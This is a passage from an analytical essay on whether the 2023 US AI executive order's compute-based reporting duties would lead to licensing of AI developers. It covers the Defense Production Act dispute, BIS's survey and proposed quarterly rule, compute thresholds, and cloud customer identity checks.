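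The enforcement-need mechanism fits better. Anderljung and Korinek pointed out that it was unclear what the government could do if Commerce learned that a company was about to deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Some existing powers might apply, such as the president's emergency powers or the FTC's power over unfair business practices, but Congress had designed none of them for this. If such a model did serious harm, the public would discover that officials had known and had been unable to act, and Congress would be very unlikely to respond by abolishing the reports.

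Reports can also be reassuring. Years of test results showing little danger would deprive supporters of licensing of their best argument, and officials who understood the technology might choose narrower rules. Narayanan and colleagues doubted that any compute threshold could identify the risky models, but they thought the reports together could improve the government's understanding of risk. This is a fair objection to the prediction of licensing, but one alarming report can lead to a law within months, while years of unremarkable ones rarely get a law repealed.

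Some critics, including Thierer in his fear about NIST's voluntary guide and Bailey in his about drug-style approval, expected an existing agency to take on a new role. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2023), a free-market group, similarly warned that private companies' safety tests would become "formal regulatory reviews" under NIST. Here too, the reasoning is that licensing becomes easier to introduce, because an agency with testers, guidelines and industry contacts already has what a new agency would find hardest to build.

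Two supporters, Anderljung and Korinek, also suggested that a new regulator might sit inside the Commerce Department and draw on the expertise of its AI Safety Institute, a model-testing body the government had just announced. They proposed that Congress or the president create the regulator openly, whereas Thierer expected the change to happen quietly, without a new law.

The usual reply is that an agency can do only what a statute allows. NIST writes standards and has no power to ban a product, and a company that ignores voluntary guidance has broken no law. This reply is strong against the prediction of formal licensing but weaker against de facto licensing, because even if one agency has no power to refuse a product, other parts of the government may. Thierer noted, for example, that the government could use its purchasing power to steer how companies develop AI. A company that doesn't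 meet the government's conditions can sell to others, but the federal government is a very large buyer.

Identity checks and reports on large training runs would show cloud companies who their biggest customers are and what they are doing. A rule against serving anyone without a licence would then require few new procedures. Microsoft had proposed roughly this in May 2023. AI as Normal Technology had also observed that a licensing law alone is not enough, because malicious developers would ignore it, and that supporters therefore proposed monitoring data centres.

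The equality mechanism could then extend the rule from foreign customers to American ones. If the government restricts a foreign start-up's training run because the model would be dangerous, voters may ask why an American start-up can build the same thing. But the statute behind the cloud rules covered only dealings with a foreign element, so domestic licensing would have needed another legal basis. Companies that own their chips could also avoid cloud providers. Banks have checked their customers' identities for decades without this leading to a licence requirement for ordinary people opening accounts.

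Togelius (2023), in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms*, took the enforcement problem much further, though he never mentioned the order. He argued that AI can run on any computer and that researchers will replace any method the government regulates, so effective regulation would require monitoring what people do on their own laptops and phones. Howard likewise thought volunteers could train large models by linking their gaming computers.

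In 2023, personal computers were unlikely to be used for a training run at the order's threshold. JD Supra's summary puts a high-end PC at a few trillion operations a second. At three trillion, a million PCs would need about a year to perform $10^{26}$ operations, even running at full speed with no delays from exchanging data over home internet connections. A regulator concerned only with runs of that size could leave laptops unregulated. Togelius's argument gets stronger as algorithms improve, because a dangerous model might then need far less computation.

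**Habit**

Before October 2023, almost no federal rule mentioned training compute or model weights. The order gave these terms official definitions that drafters of later bills could copy. Once the government requires reports on large training runs, people who have never thought about the matter may assume that overseeing them is the government's job. Volokh's attitude-altering mechanism works best on people without firm opinions, who in 2023 included most voters and probably most members of Congress. Political momentum also favored licensing, because supporters of regulation had just won their first large victory.

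An executive order is a poor way to form habits, however, because a later president can reverse it. Sinofsky recalled that Trump reversed several of Barack Obama's orders on his first day in office and that Biden then reversed several of Trump's. Wolfe made the same point about this order. A first step can also provoke opposition, as this one did within a week, when critics sent the letter to Biden. And reporting might have satisfied some legislators who felt that something had to be done about AI, so that they lost interest in anything stronger.

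The letter's complaint also suggests a way that reporting could lead to licensing, although its signatories apparently did not make the connection. If reporting drove small companies out, the remaining companies would include OpenAI and Microsoft, which had asked for licensing. This would be an example of Volokh's political-power mechanism. The first step is doubtful, however, because a company that can spend $70 million on one training run is unlikely to go out of business over the paperwork.

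Of the five routes, the agency route and the information route (in its enforcement-need form) were the most plausible in late 2023. A frightening event would make both more plausible, but it could also lead to licensing by itself, which makes them hard to test.

### What would count as the prediction coming true

Apart from Bailey's "quickly", the critics did not say when the licensing they feared would come, and most did not describe it. Judging them fairly means deciding what would count as a correct prediction before looking at what happened.

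One test of the predictions is whether a duty to seek permission arose, and at what stage. A licence to train would match the worst fears of 2023, because it would let the government prevent a model from being made. A licence to release would match Bailey's comparison with drugs and Thierer's permission slips. A licence needed only for export would be a weaker match, because an American company could still train a model and sell it at home. Open models are an exception, because posting their weights on the internet makes them available abroad. An export rule that covered published weights would therefore be, in practice, a rule about release.

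**Was the duty formal or de facto?** A formal duty appears in a statute, regulation or order, and a company that ignores it can expect a penalty. De facto licensing is harder to recognise because companies often consult governments willingly. A company that shares a model with government testers but is free to ignore their advice is not being licensed. The best evidence of de facto licensing would be a company that delayed, changed or withdrew a model only because officials had not agreed to it. What the company expected to happen if it went ahead would also matter.

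The slippery-slope prediction depends on whether the 2023 reporting duties helped cause any later licensing, and the five routes suggest what evidence to look for. If information was the cause, officials should have relied on the reports when they argued for stronger powers. If an agency took on a new job, the later system should use the same staff and testing methods. If licensing came by the cloud route, providers should be turning customers away. If habit was the cause, later laws should borrow the order's definitions or cite it as a precedent. A new control that showed none of these signs, rested on a different statute and followed a new alarm about AI would fit Ng's sentence, in which fear produces licensing directly, but would give little support to the claim that reporting leads to licensing.

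## 2024: the dispute over the Defense Production Act

In early 2024 the critics shifted their focus from what the order might lead to, to whether Biden had the power to issue it. He had based the developers' reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War to secure production for national defence. If the Act did not let a president demand information from AI companies, the duty was unlawful. The dispute also bears on the prediction of licensing, because the fastest way to introduce licensing would be for a president to do it under an existing law.

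### How the Act works

Congress wrote the Act in seven parts, called titles, and has since let four lapse. The remaining three give the president quite different powers. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 legal memo from the Institute for Law & AI, describes them.

| Part of the Act | What the president can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Title I | Make companies fill some contracts before others, and allocate materials, services and facilities | During the Covid-19 pandemic, federal agencies required companies to make masks and ventilators to a government timetable |
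| Title III | Pay for new production capacity through loans, subsidies and promises to buy | The Defense Department awarded $133 million for mask production in April 2020 |
| Title VII | Use various other powers, including section 705's power to demand information | The Commerce Department surveys industries that matter to defence |

Under Title I, a company that receives an order with a government priority rating must fill it before its unrated orders. Title III relies on financial incentives rather than orders. The pandemic made both titles well known, and *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some people came to see the Act as a way to "nationalize" industry. The reporting duty seems to have relied only on section 705, but an AI company might well have been alarmed to find the Act in an executive order about AI.

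The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that also runs export controls, is the usual user of section 705. Under its rules, BIS must first settle the scope and purpose of a survey and check that no other authoritative source already has the data. It then sends companies a questionnaire about, for example, their suppliers, customers, finances and research. Companies must answer by a deadline, even if they have signed confidentiality agreements with their customers. BIS treats the answers as confidential and uses them to study the industry and recommend policies, and it does not approve or reject anything a company does as part of the survey.

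All these powers must serve the "national defense", a term Congress has repeatedly broadened. In 1950 it covered military and atomic energy operations. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) describes how Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and, after the attacks of September 2001, the protection of critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure covers physical and computer systems whose loss would badly damage national security, the economy or public health.

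### The case against using it

On 2 February 2024 twenty state attorneys general, led by Sean Reyes of Utah, wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. According to the Utah Attorney General's summary, they argued that the Act lets a president order the production of materials for military defence but not supervise the development of a new technology. They said that mandatory testing and reporting would give the federal government a "gatekeeping function", though section 4.2 did not let anyone refuse companies permission to proceed.

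In a passage of the letter that Fox News quoted, the attorneys general also called the reporting duty a "pretext" that would let officials find out who was developing models, supervise the work, and "exert pressure to bend those AI models to the administration's liking". This prediction is close to a forecast of de facto licensing, and it is more specific about the mechanism than most of what critics wrote in 2023. But the attorneys general feared political censorship in the name of fighting disinformation more than they feared officials holding back dangerous models.

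Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, made the fullest legal case against using the Act on 21 March, in testimony to a House subcommittee. He argued that the Act exists to increase production, whereas the order would discourage it by burdening anyone who built a large enough model. He said America already led the world in AI, so there was no shortage for the Act to fix. In his view, the order would mainly produce many filings and "a legal precedent for unilateral Presidential regulation of the economy". He added that Congress was considering dozens of AI bills, and that a president could not act ahead of it by citing an old statute. He also called the Act an emergency power and said there was no emergency. The order's "ongoing" reports had no end date, which suggested to him that the administration expected its supposed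 emergency to last indefinitely.

The subcommittee's chairwoman, Nancy Mace, agreed with him, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's transcript, *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). She also repeated a practical objection from John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution that a government file on the country's most advanced AI systems would give foreign hackers a list of targets. Hackers had broken into Raimondo's email the year before. The risk of hacking is a good reason to collect less information or guard it better, but it doesn't affect whether the Act allows the government to collect it.

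Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, came closest at the hearing to describing the order as licensing. She said it signalled to innovators that the government expected them to take a "seek permission first approach". She also said, wrongly, that developers would have to submit to government-run red-teaming. The order asked companies to report on red-team tests but did not put the government in charge of them. The order might reasonably have made investors worry that a permission requirement would come next, but developers still did not need permission in March 2024.

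### The defence

The administration did little to defend its reading of the Act in public, and the Commerce Department did not answer Fox News's request for comment. The administration's legal theory has to be inferred from the order, which said that the reports would ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and critical infrastructure. On this theory, the armed forces and the power grid cannot depend on AI that is easy to steal or sabotage, so the government needs to know how developers test and protect it.

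At the hearing, Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings, the Democrats' witness, called the order "preparation" rather than overreach and said Biden had turned to the Act because Congress had not acted. Representative Gerald Connolly went further, arguing that when one branch of government leaves an urgent problem alone, another has to deal with it. His argument may be a fair complaint about Congress, but it is legally weak. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills, even though he thought he needed the steel for the Korean War.

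The Institute for Law & AI offered a better defence. In a memo, it called the main public objections "legally dubious" and pointed to the breadth of section 705. BIS had run compulsory surveys under this section for years, and had surveyed the American AI industry in 1994.

This history undercuts the answers two of the critics gave at a congressional hearing. A congressman asked whether anyone had used the Act to extract information from companies instead of encouraging production. Thierer replied that he was not aware of it, and Chilson said he knew of no case before the AI order. Yet Chilson had written in his testimony for the same hearing that section 705 was most commonly used for assessments of industry. He may have meant that those assessments helped the government decide where to increase production. That would distinguish them from the AI reports, but by much less than his answer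 implied.

The claim about emergencies is also weak. Mehra, who thought the order unlawful, quotes a passage of the Act about meeting defence requirements "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". BIS surveys industries in peacetime too. The Institute for Law & AI did find that one president, George H. W. Bush, disliked the practice. He said in 1992 that collecting industrial data from companies in peacetime would intrude inappropriately on the lives of their owners and workers. His remark has no legal force, but it shows that unease about section 705 is older than the argument over AI.

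The objection about production is harder to answer. Reports on computing clusters and planned training runs are much like an ordinary survey, because they show how much AI the country can produce. Results from testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons don't show this. The Act protects systems whose loss would be a disaster, but the order covered models because using them might cause one. A government lawyer could reply that a dangerous model threatens critical infrastructure, which the Act also protects, but this reads a law about supply very broadly. The memo itself described the use of section 705 as aggressive by historical standards, partly because earlier surveys had collected information at a single point in time and these reports would continue indefinitely.

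On the day of the signing, Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) said presidents routinely use the Defense Production Act's authority. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, called the order's use of the Act unprecedented. It was routine to demand information from an industry under section 705, but not to demand regular safety results from the developers of a new technology.

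### What a lawful order might require

Ashley Mehra, then a law student at Yale writing for the free-market Mercatus Center, examined how Trump could lawfully use the Act for AI. She took her main test from a federal appeals court's ruling on one of President Clinton's orders. The court required a clear "nexus" between a president's demands and the purposes of the statute he cites, so an order on AI would need a concrete connection to defence capabilities. Mehra also wanted the order to address specific rather than speculative threats and to serve tangible defence needs.

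Mehra thought a president could use the Act to pay for autonomous weapons or protect the supply of chips, both of which are conventional uses. But she also suggested requiring developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on defence networks. Biden's order had not told anyone how to train a model. She expected courts to defer to a president who made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, so she did not object to compulsory disclosure as such. In her view, a president who gave better reasons could demand more of developers than Biden had.

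Mehra also thought the reports looked more useful for designing future regulation than for protecting the supply of anything. Reporting could lead to licensing by giving the government the information it needed to design licensing rules. She objected on legal grounds that the government could not claim to need the data to administer the Act if it was collecting the data to write rules that the Act did not authorise.

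### Attempts to stop the duty

The first lawsuit sought only government records, so even a complete victory would have left the reporting duty in force. In November 2023 the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, the sister organisation of the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, had requested records from Commerce and NIST, starting with any that showed what legal authority Commerce had to demand the reports. This was a sensible question, since the order had cited the whole Act and no particular section. Neither agency produced the records in time, and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) sued for them on 10 January under the Freedom of Information Act. It announced the case in Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach* (2024), saying that AI was "a reality, not an emergency".

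When the Institute for Law & AI wrote its memo, nobody had sued over the reporting duty itself. The few large developers the duty covered had the clearest grounds to challenge it. But several of them, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, so they probably saw little to gain from a lawsuit.

Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune opposed using the Act for AI, but Congress passed no law against it. The Act's expiry date gave opponents another opportunity, since nearly all of its powers were due to end on 30 September 2025 unless Congress renewed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*. In March 2024, a House committee held a hearing on renewal, which Americans for Prosperity's *Defense Production Act* describes as the House's first on the Act in over a decade. The foundation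 sent the committee a letter, and in October it opposed the detailed reporting rule that BIS had proposed.

The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* proposed that Congress define the Act's uses more narrowly and require its own approval for new interpretations, which would have let it block new readings of section 705. Letting the Act expire would have been blunter and perhaps slower, because under the U.S. Code the president may keep demanding information for two years after the Act lapses. The expiration deadline did not affect the reporting duty in Biden's order, because Trump revoked the order eight months earlier. No court had ruled by then on whether the duty was lawful.

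### What this means for the prediction of licensing

The critics' legal argument weakens their prediction. If section 705 only lets the government ask questions, no president can use it to make developers wait for permission. Any reading of the section broad enough to allow a licence would also allow a report, so someone who was 80% sure that the courts would strike down the reporting duty should have been at least as sure that they would strike down a licence based on the same section. The courts have also become reluctant to find powers of great economic or political significance in vague statutes. Mehra thought this might count against the reports, and it would count far more heavily against licensing. The Institute for Law & AI, which was much friendlier to the order, gave "no" as its short answer when it asked whether existing laws could support a full system for tracking and licensing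 advanced AI.

Chilson's warning about precedent is the best defense of the prediction. An unlawful measure can last if nobody with grounds to sue does so. Mehra cited Trump's use of the Act in 2020 to keep meat-processing plants open and Biden's use of it in 2022 to speed up baby formula production. She thought both had gone beyond the law, but both orders took effect.

Requiring companies to report information does not set a precedent for refusing them permission. Mace asked the witnesses whether a later president could use the same justification to demand sensitive plans from companies in any new field of technology. Chilson replied that the order had "no limiting principle" and that he expected people to "continue to walk down this road". He was probably right, but that would mean extending reporting duties to fields such as robotics or gene editing, which a president could do using section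 705.

Title I offers a more direct route to a licence. The Institute for Law & AI described how the government could in theory allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met conditions set by BIS, or order companies to put other work ahead of developing dangerous models. Either would amount to a partial licence to train. The institute considered this unlikely because no president had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, even during the pandemic. The objection that the Act is for increasing production would also be much stronger against an order that stopped a company from producing something.

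Some people did want to use the Act further. *The White House Chapter*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, listed it among the existing powers that the White House could apply to AI. Lawfare later listed it among a few statutes that might let Trump require vetting of AI models, and in 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it in a dispute with an AI company. But these ideas concerned the Act as a whole, which any president could use whether or not Biden had asked developers for reports.

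The limits of section 705 offer less protection against de facto licensing, since officials can put pressure on a company without any legal power to do so. Thierer warned at the hearing about "jawboning", in which officials informally pressure companies to do what they could not lawfully order. The section does make it harder for officials to embarrass a company by releasing test results they dislike. If the company asks for confidentiality, they may not publish its answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

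Congress could also have required licences by passing a new law, regardless of what the Defense Production Act allowed. Such a law could have outlasted the president who signed it, whereas a later president could undo Biden's order in a single step, as Thierer himself observed.

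## 2024: how the reporting duty was put into effect

While critics disputed the law, the Commerce Department sent a compulsory questionnaire to selected companies in January 2024. In September, BIS proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. The rule never took effect, so the questionnaire is the only demand the government is publicly known to have made of developers under section 4.2(a).

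### The January questionnaire

According to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), Gina Raimondo said at an event of Stanford University's Hoover Institution in late January that the administration was preparing to use the Defense Production Act to make companies tell the government about models trained with a significant amount of computing power, and about their safety tests. BIS issued the survey on 26 January, two days before the order's deadline. In the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), BIS later described the recipients as companies "identified as developing or planning to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, but did not name them.

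Officials described the exercise in different ways. The White House wrote in its 29 January fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), that developers of the most powerful systems "now must share" this information, as if a permanent duty had begun. By September, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was calling it a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The second description seems more accurate, because the order had asked for information "on an ongoing basis" and BIS needed the later rule to set up ongoing reporting.

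The best public evidence of what BIS asked comes from the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body with nearly 400 member companies. The improvements to the survey that SIIA (2024) suggested in a letter about the September rule indicate that it covered, among other things, scores on standard benchmarks, tests for dangerous capabilities, when a company would "pause" development or deployment, and the role of outside evaluators. SIIA thought it would often be better to ask whether a company had the right safeguards than to focus on pausing. It added that outside evaluators usually cannot judge whether a model is suitable for deployment.

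A licensing authority would want much the same information, because it has to decide when a developer should stop and whose judgement to trust. But BIS was apparently asking companies about their own policies. A company with no plan to pause under any circumstances could report that and continue development.

In October 2024 the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* listed three things that companies had reported to the government: the results of their red-team tests, their plans to train powerful models, and the large computing clusters they owned. The department gave no names, numbers or findings. The Bureau of Industry and Security's survey rules, *15 CFR Part 702*, make a company's answers confidential, and anyone who wilfully breaks that confidentiality faces the same maximum penalty as a company that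 refuses to answer.

Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, spoke as if companies had to meet a safety standard. In an interview for *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024), he said that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies needed "to meet that bar". No such bar existed at the time, because companies did not yet have to follow a common standard for the tests. Still, a developer who read the interview might well have hesitated to release a model with alarming results, and de facto licensing could begin this way.

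### The rule BIS proposed in September

BIS published its proposal on 11 September and took comments until 11 October. The proposal would add section 702.7 to the bureau's existing rules for industry surveys. In June, Raimondo had defended the duty to a congressman by pointing out that modern defence depends on technology such as AI and drones. BIS developed this argument in the proposal, writing that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software were already using AI. It said the government therefore needed to know how many American companies were building the most capable models, and whether those models were reliable and hard to attack. The government would use the answers to decide, for example, whether to stimulate development or invest in defences against misuse.

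The rule covered any American citizen, permanent resident or organisation, including foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. They would have had to report if they carried out a training run of more than $10^{26}$ operations, acquired or possessed a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The process had several steps:

1. The developer or cluster owner emails BIS by the 15th of January, April, July or October, listing what it plans for the next six months.
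2. BIS sends detailed questions, and the company has 30 days to answer.
3. If an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it. If BIS wants something clarified, it has seven days, though it can ask for more.
4. A company with nothing further to report must confirm this every quarter, and may stop only after seven such quarters in a row.

A developer did not have to wait for any of these steps before starting to train a model. If a company decided on 20 April to start a training run on 1 May, its next notification would have been due on 15 July, more than ten weeks after training began. If it had planned the run earlier and reported it on 15 April, its answers to BIS's questions could still have been due after 1 May.

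BIS would have asked companies about their training, weights and red-team results. It added a fourth topic, covering other information about safety and reliability or about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". BIS presented this as one of the order's requirements, although section 4.2(a) lists only the first three. It also wrote that its questions "may not be limited to" the four topics.

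There were no new penalties. BIS could subpoena a company that did not answer, and the court orders, fines and prison terms of section 705 would have applied as before.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced, and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours a quarter. The 333 hours are the minimum per company, because fewer companies would mean more hours for each, though the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called them the maximum. At $300 an hour, 333 hours cost about $100,000, or roughly 0.14% of a $70 million training run. Even if BIS's estimate was ten times too low, the paperwork would not have driven a company out of frontier AI.

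### What happened to the thresholds

BIS kept the order's main figure for models and changed most of the details around it.

| Condition | Order's interim version | BIS's proposal | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| General models | A model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations | A training run of more than $10^{26}$ operations | Much the same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than $10^{23}$ operations | Left to a separate survey | Narrower quarterly rule |
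| Cluster speed | $10^{20}$ operations a second | The same, "without sparsity" | Clearer, and possibly narrower |
| Cluster networking | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | Narrower |
| Cluster location | Machines in a single data centre | No such condition | Wider |

Some chips can run faster by skipping multiplications by zero, a technique called sparsity. Manufacturers often advertise this faster speed, which can be double the ordinary one. BIS's wording counted only the ordinary speed, so an owner could have had 100,000 chips that each perform $10^{15}$ ordinary operations a second before crossing the threshold. If the advertised speed had counted, 50,000 could have been enough.

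The change from models to training runs bears on Dylan Dean's worry about small firms that fine-tune Meta's models. BIS counted fine-tuning as training, but the reporting duty depended on the size of a run. Although BIS did not say so explicitly, the natural reading is that a firm adapting someone else's model would count only its own computing, which would be far below $10^{26}$ operations.

Dropping the single-building condition was the only change that clearly widened the duty, because two data centres joined by fast enough links could then have counted as one cluster. BIS moved biology models out of the quarterly rule and left them to a separate survey, for which it gave no date, but it did not abandon their lower threshold.

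### The comments

The industry groups mostly wanted less paperwork. SIIA asked for reports once or twice a year and the Chamber for one a year, and both thought BIS had underestimated the work involved. They also asked whether a company would have to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. Both were worried about security. SIIA objected to sending secrets about AI models by email and recommended that BIS collect only what national defence required. Neither group asked BIS to withdraw the rule or warned that it would lead to licensing, and SIIA supported the order's general aims. Their members included the kind of company that would have to file the reports, so both groups had good reason to warn about licensing if they expected it to follow.

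The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) wanted the rule withdrawn. In its statement of 7 October, it repeated its legal objection to the use of the Defense Production Act and added that the reports would discourage innovation, put trade secrets at risk and continue indefinitely. Its analyst Thomas Kimbrell called the administration's actions "a dangerous precedent" and preferred voluntary collaboration with companies. The statement reflects a fear of government control throughout, but it did not mention licensing.

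The comment most useful to anyone predicting licensing came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute called the rule "a promising first step" and asked for much more. In its comment, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024) proposed that companies report unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week and hand over the raw data from red-team tests, along with anonymised profiles of the testers. Employees would get a confidential channel to BIS, the government would keep a register of large collections of advanced chips, and cloud companies would check the identities of their big American customers.

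Chaudhry supported the last proposal by citing an existing precedent for checking foreign customers. This closely resembles Volokh's equality mechanism, in which a rule for one group becomes an argument for applying it to another. Chaudhry then described security features built into chips. With the right features, he wrote, "future measures like licensing" could control the use of hardware by granting permission for approved uses and withdrawing it from users who engaged in unapproved or unreported activities. He did not say whether the government would grant the permissions. But if a chip stopped working for someone who had failed to file a report, the reporting duty would become much like a licence.

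In a letter to BIS, at least one supporter had outlined the path that critics described. But BIS did not propose a chip register, domestic identity checks or on-chip controls, and it never finished the milder rule it did propose. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a little over three months after the comment period closed. No final rule had added section 702.7 by 20 July 2026, when eCFR's *Title 15*, the online edition of the federal regulations, showed that BIS's survey rules still ended at section 702.6.

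### Did the duty grow?

The reporting duty was to expand modestly, from a single questionnaire to quarterly reporting with open-ended questions and almost two years of follow-up after a company's last reportable activity. This planned expansion fits Andrew Ng's prediction that reporting requirements become more burdensome over time.

BIS did not expand the reporting duty toward small developers. It kept the general model threshold unchanged, and two of its three changes to the cluster definition excluded machines or ruled out a broader reading. It also expected technical progress to bring more companies above the thresholds, and wrote that updating the thresholds might limit their number. Such an update would raise the thresholds, whereas critics had feared that Commerce would lower them.

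The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not propose any power to refuse a training run, delay a release or set conditions on either. It came closest to a condition in its press release, where it called the information vital for ensuring that AI technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", but the proposed rule contained no such standards. BIS wrote only that the answers would help the government decide whether further action was necessary, which allowed for later rules but did not commit the government to making them.

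There is no public record of an official using a company's answers against it. That does not rule out private pressure, because the answers were confidential and an official could have raised concerns by phone without leaving a record. An open attempt to block a model would have been much harder to hide. BIS also promised survey recipients that their individual answers would not affect their eligibility for government funding, which removed one obvious form of pressure.

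By late October 2024, Commerce's AI Safety Institute had signed voluntary agreements with two leading developers and completed one test of a model before its release. This testing was separate from the reporting duty. The institute was part of NIST, while BIS collected the compulsory reports.

### When models crossed the line

The duty's practical effect depended on how many models it covered. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler had found none officially reported above $10^{26}$ operations. BIS wrote in September that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The research group Epoch AI estimates training compute from what developers disclose about their chips, costs and data. According to its paper *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its records to pass $10^{26}$ operations was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in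 February 2025, after Trump had revoked the order on 20 January.

The duty applied to training and even to plans for training, so the release date is not quite the right date to use. A run of this size takes about a month on a cluster exactly at the order's threshold, and the developer then needs time to refine and test the model. xAI had therefore probably done much of the training while the order was still in force. Whether it told BIS about the run is not public. Other companies could also have been training large models in 2024, and Commerce did receive reports of plans to do so.

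Some of Epoch AI's estimates are rough. It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic also released in February 2025, at $3.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations, with a plausible range that just reaches the threshold. It put Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4 at $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ but labelled the number speculative, with a range from half the threshold to twice it. The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in July 2026 was Grok 4's, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$. The records leave out unannounced models, so one of those could have passed the threshold before Grok-3, although Epoch AI thinks the largest models usually become public.

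In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would have passed $10^{26}$ operations by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by 2030. If the order had survived with its threshold unchanged, BIS would soon have gone from receiving reports on almost no models to receiving them on dozens.

This timing makes 2024 a poor test of whether reporting leads to licensing. The enforcement-need argument depends on officials learning of a dangerous model that they cannot stop, which could hardly happen with no known model above the threshold on the market. Suppose someone thought in 2023 that reporting had a 30% chance of leading to licensing, and that if it was going to, there was a one-in-ten chance of seeing some sign of it in such an empty first year. Seeing no sign should then lower the estimate only to

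$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7} \approx 28\%$$

The lack of movement toward licensing in 2024 is stronger evidence against predictions of fast change, such as Bailey's that safety-testing rules would "quickly" become drug-style approval. If there was a one in two chance of an early sign that year, assuming licensing was coming, then seeing none lowers the same 30% estimate to about 18%.

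BIS's choices are better evidence than the missing models, because BIS could make them before a dangerous model appeared. The lack of a power to refuse is weak evidence of what officials wanted, since section 705 probably gave them no way to create one. But Commerce was free to lower the threshold, and officials knew that it covered almost no existing model. A department eager to extend its reach could have adopted the European Union's lower figure, but BIS proposed to keep $10^{26}$.

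## 2024 to 2026: cloud customer checks and export licences for model weights

The quarterly reporting rule that BIS proposed in September 2024 gave officials no power to refuse anything, but the bureau was also working on rules that did. A cloud rule would have let the Commerce Department bar some foreign customers from American cloud services, and an export rule required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad. Both rules covered dealings with foreigners and did not rely on the Defense Production Act.

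### Identity checks for cloud customers

The cloud rule began as a measure against hackers. Someone abroad can rent an American server under a false name, attack from it and give it up before investigators find out who paid. Trump responded in *Executive Order 13984* (2021) with the identity checks and special measures that Biden's order later built on. His national security adviser, O'Brien (2021), said this closed a "longstanding, critical, security loophole".

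The cloud customer checks did not involve AI until Biden's Executive Order 14110 added reports on training runs, five months after Microsoft had proposed customer checks for computing. In its notice to Congress, the White House described the additions as "record-keeping and reporting requirements".

The Commerce Department published its proposal on 29 January 2024, three days after its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent AI developers their questionnaire. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (BIS, 2024) combined both presidents' instructions in a single rule. Every American cloud company would have to run a "customer identification programme" and make sure its foreign resellers ran one too. In its announcement, BIS compared this to the know-your-customer checks that other industries already carry out. According to the law firm Fenwick, the checks would cover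 foreign people with existing accounts as well as those opening new ones, and the definition of a cloud service included "bare-metal" servers, which are whole machines rented to one customer.

The cloud company, not the developer, would report a foreign customer's large training run. Identifying such a run is difficult. A provider knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, which gives an upper limit on the number of operations. But the customer could be training a new model or answering questions with an existing one, and the bill would look the same. To tell which, the provider would have to ask the customer or monitor what the machines were doing.

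The special measures were the proposal's strongest provisions. National Law Review lists the power to "prohibit or restrict access" to American clouds among the proposal's three central aims, and Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) describes prohibitions and conditions that the Secretary of Commerce could place on customers from certain countries. This power to ban differs a little from licensing, because a foreign customer could rent computing without permission until Commerce made a finding against that customer or its country.

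A report of a training run would not have been enough for such a finding, because the 2021 order tied the special measures to malicious hacking. Still, Commerce would have held both the reports and the power to close accounts. If a provider reported that a foreign start-up was training a model that was good at breaking into computers, officials would know whom to investigate. This is about as clear an example as there is of the information route from reporting to refusal, although the power to refuse predated the reports.

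One question in the proposal came closer to licensing American companies. Fenwick notes that Commerce asked whether the government should approve providers' identification programmes in advance. If Commerce had adopted the idea, an American cloud company might have needed official approval to do business with foreigners, and the Administrative Procedure Act counts that kind of approval as a licence. The requirement would have loosely resembled the licensing of data centres in Microsoft's blueprint. But Commerce only asked the question, along with others about audits and about whether small firms would find the programmes harder to set up.

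### Objections to the checks

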